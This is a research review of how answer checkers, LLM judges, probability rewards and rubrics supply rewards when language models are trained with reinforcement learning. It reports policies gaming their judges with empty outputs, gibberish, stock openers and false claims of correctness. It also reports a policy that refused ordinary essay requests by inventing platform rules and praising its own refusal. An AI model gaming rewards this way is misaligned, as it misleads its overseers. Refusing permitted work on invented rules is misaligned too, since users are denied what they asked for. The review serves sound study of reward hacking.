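A rule-based checker accepts an answer only if its rules can match that answer to the reference. Wrong answers rarely match by accident, but the checker also rejects correct answers in forms its rules don't cover. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, describe a trigonometry problem with the reference answer π/4, for which a checker rejected 45°. These are the same angle, but a program that compares only the two answers has no information that the question asks for an angle. In another problem, the reference answer was a binomial coefficient, and the checker rejected the same quantity written as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

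Huang and colleagues tested three widely used checkers on problems from four maths training sets and one general science set. GPT-4o labelled the outputs as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. The table shows each checker's recall (the share of correct outputs it accepted) on outputs from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model.

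| Checker | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 throughout, so nearly every accepted answer was correct. The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. Recall was higher on outputs from weaker models, which solve fewer of the problems with complicated answers. A checker may therefore reject a growing share of correct answers as the policy improves.

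Judges usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones, while rule-based checkers do the reverse. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, while a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Youden's J, which is one minus the sum of these two error rates, is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge.

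Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for this leniency. A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so a phrase in the policy's output can steer that reasoning towards approval. The judge has also been trained on a vast range of text and may have learned to associate superficial features of style with correctness. But not every learned grader is lenient. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong outputs in one test but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

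### A second opinion on rejected answers

Because a checker is reliable when it accepts an answer but often unreliable when it rejects one, Huang and colleagues sent only the rejected answers to a judge. In this hybrid, an output earns the reward if either the checker or the judge accepts it. They combined the Hugging Face checker with a small untuned judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. On DeepscaleR problems, adding the judge raised recall from 0.935 to 0.968 and lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

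They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR. The model's average score on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0 with the checker alone and to 57.3 with the hybrid. Training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer, but more training with the checker did not close the gap. These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so chance may account for part of the difference.

The checker's mistakes cluster on particular problems. If they were random, raising recall by three points would barely affect training. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight outputs to the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain some of it. When a checker can't handle the form of a problem's answer, the policy gets no useful signal from that problem, however often it answers correctly. The judge may help mainly by making such problems usable. Gupta and Joshi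 report a similar gain, of 2.6 to 2.8 points, for TinyV, another small judge run only on rejected answers. TinyV lengthened each training step by 6%.

### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

To improve the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, Huang and colleagues had it generate many verdicts, kept those that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the checker had rejected, the judge's precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

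This better judge did worse when it was used as part of the reward. After about 450 training steps on DeepscaleR, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell sharply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the judge accepted both. The reward and GPT-4o's assessment diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions.

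The table compares the best checkpoints. It includes general-verifier, a judge of the same size that another group fine-tuned to check answers. The first two rows give averages over six maths benchmarks, and the last gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Training data | Checker alone | Checker and general-verifier | Checker and the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
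| DeepscaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

On science, training with the fine-tuned judge left the policy slightly below its starting score of 36.4. General-verifier did well on all three sets, so fine-tuning a judge does not always make it exploitable. General-verifier's 3.6-point lead over the checker on GPQA-Diamond is a difference of seven questions, which is weak evidence of an improvement.

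Huang and colleagues tested how common the weakness was by giving a range of judges 13 types of wrong answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and text asserting that the answer was correct. Most generative judges accepted some of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, accepted 61.6% of answers that gave an explanation instead of a result. Larger judges generally accepted fewer wrong answers, but specialising in maths seemed to make judges accept more. Averaged over all types, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% and its maths-specialised counterpart accepted 12.0%.

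These rates are a poor guide to whether a policy will exploit the judge in training. The untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish, yet the policy did not exploit it. The fine-tuned version accepted 29.5% and 10.6%, and the policy exploited both weaknesses. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find the untuned judge's flaws, but a policy trained from the same base model easily found the fine-tuned judge's flaws. A judge's average rate over many symbols may be low even if it almost always accepts one of them. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with trigger words, a policy exploited a word that reliably earned the reward but not one that earned it only half the time.

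Discriminative verifiers were much more robust. These models return a verdict without writing any reasoning that the policy's output could steer. Two versions of one such model, xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of the wrong answers in any of the main categories. When Huang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version in the hybrid, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 by step 550, compared with 20.4% for the best of the other DeepscaleR runs. This is one run on one dataset, but it lasted 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned generative judge failed.

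A more robust judge does not always bring a large gain over a good checker. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify, the Hugging Face checker, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points in the xVerify developers' own comparison.

### A reasoning model as the reward

The hybrid still needs a reference answer for every problem. *RLLM*, a Meta study by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, tested whether a reasoning judge could replace both the checker and the answer key. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the judge was Qwen3-32B, which is almost 20 times as large.

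They first trained the judge. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem in a maths and physics collection, and the larger model GPT-OSS-120B labelled the solutions correct or incorrect. This gave 18,774 examples, balanced between the two labels. The judge wrote its reasoning and a verdict for each example, and they trained it with GRPO, rewarding verdicts that matched the label. The trained judge then graded the policy's solutions to 3,000 new problems.

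Whitehouse and colleagues compared this judge with Math-Verify and with Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that returns a score without written reasoning and led a public leaderboard. They used both problems whose answers Math-Verify can check and problems whose answers it can't. The table shows the policy's average score over five maths competitions. The untrained policy scored 35.20.

| Reward | Problems that are easy to check | Problems that are hard to check |
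|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, with reference answers | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Trained judge, with reference answers | 40.87 | 43.24 |
| Trained judge, without reference answers | 41.18 | 43.41 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, without reference answers | 37.33 | 35.96 |

The judge's largest lead over the checker, almost eight points, was on problems chosen because the checker fails on them. The easy-to-check problems give a fairer comparison, and there the judge led by 1.2 to 1.6 points. Each competition has only about 30 problems, so this smaller lead is better evidence that the judge matched the checker than that it beat it. Still, the best policy was trained on problems that Math-Verify could not grade, so the judge's main value may be that it makes more problems usable for training.

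The judge also read the whole solution, so it could withhold the reward from a correct answer reached by faulty steps, whereas Math-Verify compared only final answers. Some of the gain may be knowledge transferred from a much stronger model, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The gains carried over to physics problems that the policy had not trained on, where its score rose from 15.57 to 18.75 without reference answers and to 19.36 with them.

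Whitehouse and colleagues say that to succeed, the judge must be substantially stronger than the policy and must be trained on examples from the policy it will grade. They tested the first condition by training a judge the same size as the policy. Training raised its accuracy on held-out solutions only from 56.6% to 56.9%, while the larger judge's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 81.1%. The policy's competition average was 37.79 with the small trained judge and 43.41 with the large one.

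To test the second condition, they trained copies of the large judge on solutions from a weaker Llama model or from the stronger Qwen3-8B. Meta's project summary, *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, reports that both copies became more accurate on solutions like those in their training data but did not train a better policy. CodeScaler and SWE-RM, the learned rewards for code, also benefited from examples generated by the policy or agent they would grade.

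Research on judges outside training supports the first condition. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong solutions but only 17% of a strong model's. A policy that starts out weaker than its judge may therefore become hard to grade as it improves.

The evidence is much less clear on how accurate a judge must be. In another study in the survey, judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, and those with at least 92% improved it. Yet an untrained copy of Qwen3-1.7B, which was right 56.6% of the time on a balanced set where guessing gives 50%, raised the score of Whitehouse and colleagues' policy from 35.20 to 38.84. These accuracies are hard to compare because the studies graded different solutions, and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the wrong solutions are to spot. Giving the trained judge reference answers raised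 its accuracy from 81% to 92% but did not produce a better policy.

*RLLM* does not include a run with random rewards, which can raise a Qwen model's maths scores by themselves. Some of its weaker rewards partly serve as a control. Training with a Llama-3.1-8B judge left the policy at 35.67, close to where it started, so reinforcement learning on these problems did not help with every reward. Training the judge took 128 high-end GPUs and training the policy took 64, while Math-Verify is an ordinary program that needs no training.

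### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another method avoids a checker by using the reference answer without comparing the policy's own answer to it. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training software inserts the reference answer after it. The reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer, since good reasoning should make the right answer likely.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, derive this reward from exact matching. Let x be the question, z the reasoning, y the policy's answer and y* the reference answer. If y* is the only acceptable answer, the expected reward for the reasoning is

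$$E_{y}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\right] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\} = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

where π gives the policy's probabilities. Suppose the policy would give the right answer 30% of the time after a certain piece of reasoning. An exact-match checker gives that reasoning a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while the new method, VeriFree, gives it 0.3 every time. The average is the same but the noise from sampling an answer disappears, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the update can't be higher.

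VeriFree also trains the policy directly to write the reference answer and weights this part of the update by the same probability. The weighting matters when the reasoning is bad, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of reasoning that ends with 7 apples when the correct answer is 6. Without the weighting, training the policy to write "6" after that reasoning would teach it to ignore its own conclusion.

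JEPO, from *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025), uses the logarithm of the probability instead and gives the direct training a fixed weight of 1. Its name refers to Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of the logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average:

$$E_z\left[\log \pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right] \le \log E_z\left[\pi(y^* \mid x, z)\right]$$

JEPO raises the left side, which is easy to estimate from samples, instead of the right side. Its developers intended it for long answers such as proofs, which no program can compare with a reference. Zhou and colleagues report that methods in this family have consistently produced worse policies than training with a verifier where both are possible. They suspect that the fixed weight is one reason.

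Multiplying token probabilities makes the reward very sensitive to any unlikely token. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference caused by one token, which may be a synonym the policy seldom uses. The means are 0.54 and 0.55. RLPR therefore uses the mean, subtracts the mean probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction stops the policy from earning rewards for answers that were easy to guess from the question.

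### What probability rewards match and miss

Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. They compared VeriFree with general-verifier, the small judge that Huang and colleagues also used. The results were nearly equal on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many subjects.

| Policy | Before training | General-verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
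| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |

VeriFree also led by less than a point at each size on SuperGPQA, a larger set of graduate-level questions. The comparison is imperfect because the judge's reward included penalties for bad formatting and for answers whose length differed from the reference. All the training answers were shorter than seven tokens, which suits VeriFree because it assumes one acceptable wording.

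Yu and colleagues compared RLPR with a rule-based checker on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their Qwen2.5-7B policy scored 53.6 with RLPR and 52.6 with the checker. The gap was 0.7 points for a small Gemma model and 3.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. RLPR's lead with Qwen appears to come from two additions, subtracting the no-reasoning score and filtering out questions whose rewards barely vary. Without either one, RLPR's scores on TheoremQA and Minerva, the two benchmarks used for this test, were within a point of the checker's.

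The results are consistent with the quality of the rewards. Yu and colleagues had people label eight outputs for each of 50 general questions and measured AUC within each question. The checker's AUC was 0.61 and general-verifier's was 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put the AUC of RLPR's reward at about 0.90. On mathematics the checker's AUC was already 0.95, which left little room for improvement. Adding RLPR's reward to a checker's reward on mathematics problems raised the TheoremQA score from 44.8 to 48.8 but lowered Minerva from 50.0 to 49.0.

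Like answer checkers, probability rewards have difficulty with correct answers in unexpected forms. If the reasoning leads to "45°" and the answer key has π/4, the policy may give the tokens of π/4 a low probability even though it has solved the problem. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe VeriFree as replacing a judge's false positives with the false negatives of exact matching. RLPR's averaging reduces the penalty for one unusual word, but it still gives too little credit to correct paraphrases.

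Zhou and colleagues tried to measure this loss by adding other correct forms of each answer to a set of maths problems, and the trained policy improved only slightly. But maths answers are short, and the loss could be greater for an explanation in biology or law that can be worded well in many ways. The size of the gains is also uncertain. In Yu and colleagues' reproduction, VeriFree scored 49.4 with Qwen2.5-7B, below the rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi warn that results for the same method differ between papers partly because the final evaluations use different graders.

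### Rewards without an answer key

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, removed the reference answer as well. After the policy writes a solution, a judge reads it along with a general question such as "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". With several judges or questions, the reward is a weighted sum:

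$$r = \sum_{j,k} v_j\, w_k \log p_{jk}$$

The developer chooses the judge weights v and the question weights w in advance, and p_{jk} measures how likely judge j is to give the desired answer to question k.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base learned grade-school maths from the GSM8K dataset and served as its own judge, so the judge changed as the policy did. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, and over six trials closely followed that of a policy trained by exact match with the answer key. The experiment had no comparison run that rewarded only correct formatting. Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish a solution and put the answer in the required box, since the rapid rise suggests that the model could already solve many of the problems.

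When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy filled its solutions with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that drew favorable verdicts from most of the judges.

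Giving the judge a few known answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge had the correct answer for 10% of the training problems, and declined slightly when it had only 1%. So few may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". Once the model being trained has learned to convince the judge, that probability is near 1 for every solution, so the rewards barely differ and the update is small. A judge that has the correct answer might instead assign 0.001 to a wrong solution and 0.9 to a correct one, for rewards of −6.9 and −0.1. The method does not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so these rare problems can outweigh many problems whose rewards barely differ. Rentschler and Roberts conclude that their method complements verifiable rewards and does not replace them.

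Dash and colleagues' self-judging model learned to answer yes to nearly every checklist item. They too used labelled examples, continuing to train the model as a judge on cases with known verdicts, and they added a penalty for approving everything.

The policy can also grade itself by majority vote, without a judge. It answers a question many times, and outputs that give the most common answer are rewarded. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study only 37% of these majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another and so rarely match a wrong majority. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024, a test that the model may have partly memorised. The gains came from training on small sets of problems. In another study, which used full-sized training sets, training with every self-generated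 reward eventually collapsed, within about 1,000 steps at most. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A wrong answer that becomes the majority is reinforced until almost every output gives it, and the mistake cannot be detected from the reward. In one study, requiring a machine-checked proof of the majority answer fixed this, and three models then did about as well as with correct labels.

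### Collapse onto answers with no content

Single characters fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, and at least one other judge had a similar weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a judge that tended to accept stock phrases used to introduce a solution. By the end of the run, 94.26% of the policy's outputs consisted only of "Thought Process:".

Another study ran the same training on maths problems ten times with different random seeds, using a judge that answered only yes or no. Five runs collapsed. Most of the collapsed policies wrote nothing, and they settled into this behaviour within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the judge's false positives.

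GRPO compares outputs within a group, which helps explain why the outcome could depend on the seed. Suppose a policy writes eight outputs for a problem it can't solve, and one of them is empty. If the judge accepts the empty output and rejects the other seven, the empty one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Empty outputs then become more likely on every problem, including those the policy could have solved. A run in which the policy doesn't happen to produce an empty output early on may avoid this, even with the same flawed judge.

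Judges differ greatly in how often they accept a single symbol or a stock opener as a correct answer. In one set of tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, o1 accepted 6.0% of these on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6%. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of empty symbols, but their prompt explicitly told it to reject nonsensical answers. A measured rate therefore applies only to that judge with that prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt needs to measure the rate again.

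Retraining a judge on such cases reduces false positives. In the study with ten seeds, the researchers fine-tuned the judge on content-free outputs labelled as wrong and repeated the policy training. The mean number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. The mean fell much further because a few collapsed runs had produced most of the false positives. Across two datasets, the retrained judge prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused.

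After the retraining, the researchers searched for new content-free outputs and found some that the judge still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies had not produced these outputs during these runs, but a longer run or a different policy might. Another group retrained a judge on solutions cut off near the start, all labelled incorrect, and reduced its acceptance rate for stock openers to 0.1%. They measured this on a fixed set of outputs and did not train a policy against the retrained judge.

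## Judge and rubric rewards where no verifiable reward exists

Essays and medical advice have no automatic checker, so researchers can't directly compare judge scores with verifiable rewards as they did for code and mathematics. Instead, they train a policy on one judge's scores and have a stronger reference judge grade the trained policy's outputs.

### The over-optimisation curve

This design goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how a policy's quality changes as it trains on a learned reward. Collecting human comparisons at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these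 labels. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on a smaller model's scores, and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's outputs.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the smaller model's score kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues used a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. It grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from their original values. The gain in gold score closely followed

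$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α sets how steeply the gold score climbs and β how soon it turns down. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd*. At about 2.7 times that distance, the formula puts the policy back at its original quality.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and about the same α. If α is 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a gain of 1.4 at a distance of 2.7 to a gain of 1.8 at a distance of 4.5. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

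Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score after its peak mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall.

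The gold model was right by definition in this experiment because it supplied the labels. A reference judge in a real project is better than the judge used for training, but its preferences may still differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their design. They add that real reward models may make correlated errors. They also say their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the curve may not hold for policies that can.

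### How criteria become a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained policies on rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a separate rubric for each prompt after reading a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria. In one version of the reward, the judge marks each criterion as met (c = 1) or unmet (c = 0), and the reward is the weighted share met:

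$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer is only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula, uses the patient's data correctly and gives the full 780 meets criteria with a combined weight of 1.7, so it scores 0.32. An answer that says only "about 150" scores 0.19. The answer with the wrong dose scores higher because it contains more of the items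 in the rubric.

In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10, so it can give a serious error more weight than the formula does. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with a judge that scores outputs from 1 to 10 without a rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with the judge without a rubric, using rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond.

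The HealthBench gain is weaker evidence than the GPQA-Diamond gain, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the final policies. A policy that had learned to exploit this judge would also have scored well in the evaluation. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so its result does not depend on a judge. However, the 7% relative gain there is small: about 2.5 points, or five of the 198 questions, if the model started in the mid-thirties, as Huang and colleagues' copy of it did.

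To separate the effect of rubrics from that of reference answers, Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt and the output | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
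| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Much of the benefit therefore depends on first having a good answer.

Rubrics also helped weak judges more than strong ones. In another comparison, switching from direct scores to rubrics raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini. Removing the pitfall criteria did not change the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating a policy's mistakes, so the pitfall criteria they write rarely penalise anything important.

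### Overlap with a reference text

If a reference answer contributes so much, a much simpler comparison with it might be enough. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, used BLEU, an old measure of translation quality that counts how many of an output's word sequences also appear in a reference text. If pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences found in the reference, then

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = B \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

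where B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

Chang and colleagues first checked how often BLEU matched people's choices between two chatbot answers. With five model-written references per prompt, it matched 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. BLEU needed good references, and agreement fell to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

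They then trained three models with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts where the models' outputs had the lowest BLEU scores. Most of these prompts were writing tasks. The table shows averages over four instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
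| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU trailed the reward model by 1.3 points on the larger Qwen model and 2.4 on the smaller one, and led it by 0.6 on Llama. The random-reward runs show that not just any reward would have helped the Qwen models. For Llama, training directly to imitate the references worked better than either kind of reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.1-mini judged the outputs on all four benchmarks, so Chang and colleagues also had two co-authors compare 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's output at least as good in 67.5% of pairs and the other in 52.5%. The second therefore preferred the output of the model trained with a reward model in nearly half of the pairs. Still, the comparison shows that the BLEU-trained model had not simply learned to write nonsense that overlaps with the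 reference texts.

A good reference limits what a policy can gain by exploiting BLEU, because the surest way to raise the score is to write something close to the reference. But BLEU undervalues correct answers that take a different form from the reference. When Chang and colleagues analyzed their results by subject, they found that BLEU agreed poorly with reward models on mathematics and reasoning.

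### The price of a cheaper judge

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied how much worse a policy performs when a cheap judge grades its answers against rubrics during training. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical prompts from HealthBench, and the largest one also on legal and financial prompts from a similar benchmark, PRBench. They chose 12 training judges from 52 candidates and used three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as reference judges.

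For each benchmark, they measured the gap in score between the policy trained with a given judge and the best policy trained with any of the judges. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, the average gap was 1.0 point on a 100-point scale, and the policy kept 95% of the available improvement over the untrained model. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus. They also tested choosing the cheapest judge that agreed with a reference judge on at least 80% of criteria, or the cheapest judge overall if none did. This gave an average gap of 2.7 points, but the gap reached 6.2 on the full HealthBench evaluation, where the policy kept only 46% of the available improvement.

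The one-point figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers picked Gemma after seeing how well its policies did. Chance also affects the differences, since the researchers ran no controlled repeats and used only 140 tasks in the HealthBench evaluation. They never trained a policy with a reference judge, so the loss from using a cheap judge instead of the best one is unknown.

Agreement with the reference judges did not reliably identify the best judge for training. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the policy it trained scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for Grok's. The judge with the lowest agreement did do harm, leaving the smallest policy well below its untrained score. Qwen3 8B also collapsed when a copy of itself was the judge, even though that copy agreed with the reference judges at least as much as Gemma 4 26B did.

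Plesner and colleagues did not test specifically for exploitation, and their runs lasted only 101 steps. Three other studies did test for it, mostly in longer runs.

### Policies that fooled the reference judge too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a newer version of Gao and colleagues' design. Their reference judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored outputs from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

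The policies exploited every judge that did not reason. Most reached the maximum training score of 9, while their scores from the reference judge rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

When the judges had learned to reason from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, the reference judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The table compares several judges by their agreement with the reference judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

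| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on a fixed set of outputs again did not predict the result of training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, but the policies trained with it scored far better under the reference judge than those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judges.

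Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that high scores did not mean reasoning judges had solved the problem. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the Llama-3.1-8B policy refused, saying that platform rules forbade writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The researchers found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to warn against it, but the judge still gave these outputs high scores.

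The strategy also worked on a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-V2, where a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares two answers instead of scoring one. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of outputs scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. It got these scores by making up requirements that its answer already met and adding them to the user's request.

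The reasoning judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b in detail, so they may have inherited its weaknesses. A policy that learned to exploit those weaknesses would then get high scores from the reference judge too. This would explain why policies trained with the other judges did not get such scores, but GPT-4.1's scores suggest that the weaknesses are not limited to one family of models. Liu and colleagues' result is the clearest example of a failure that a reference judge did not detect. The training judge's and reference judge's scores rose together, and only reading the outputs revealed that the policy had stopped doing the task.

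### Wrong credit and missing criteria

A rubric score can rise without the output improving, either because the judge credits criteria that the output does not meet or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts with two judges. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both.

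To measure the judge's errors, they compared the policy's outputs every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last comparison. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance in the rubric.

| Judge and subject | Share of newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
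| Weak judge, science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong judge, medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong judge, science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These shares are much higher than the judges' overall error rates partly because they count only changes. If the judge rejects a borderline criterion once and accepts it the next time, the criterion counts as newly credited even if the policy has learned nothing. These cases also make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. The rise under the weak judge therefore doesn't measure exploitation alone, but other evidence also suggests exploitation. The weak judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off, and the medical policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training.

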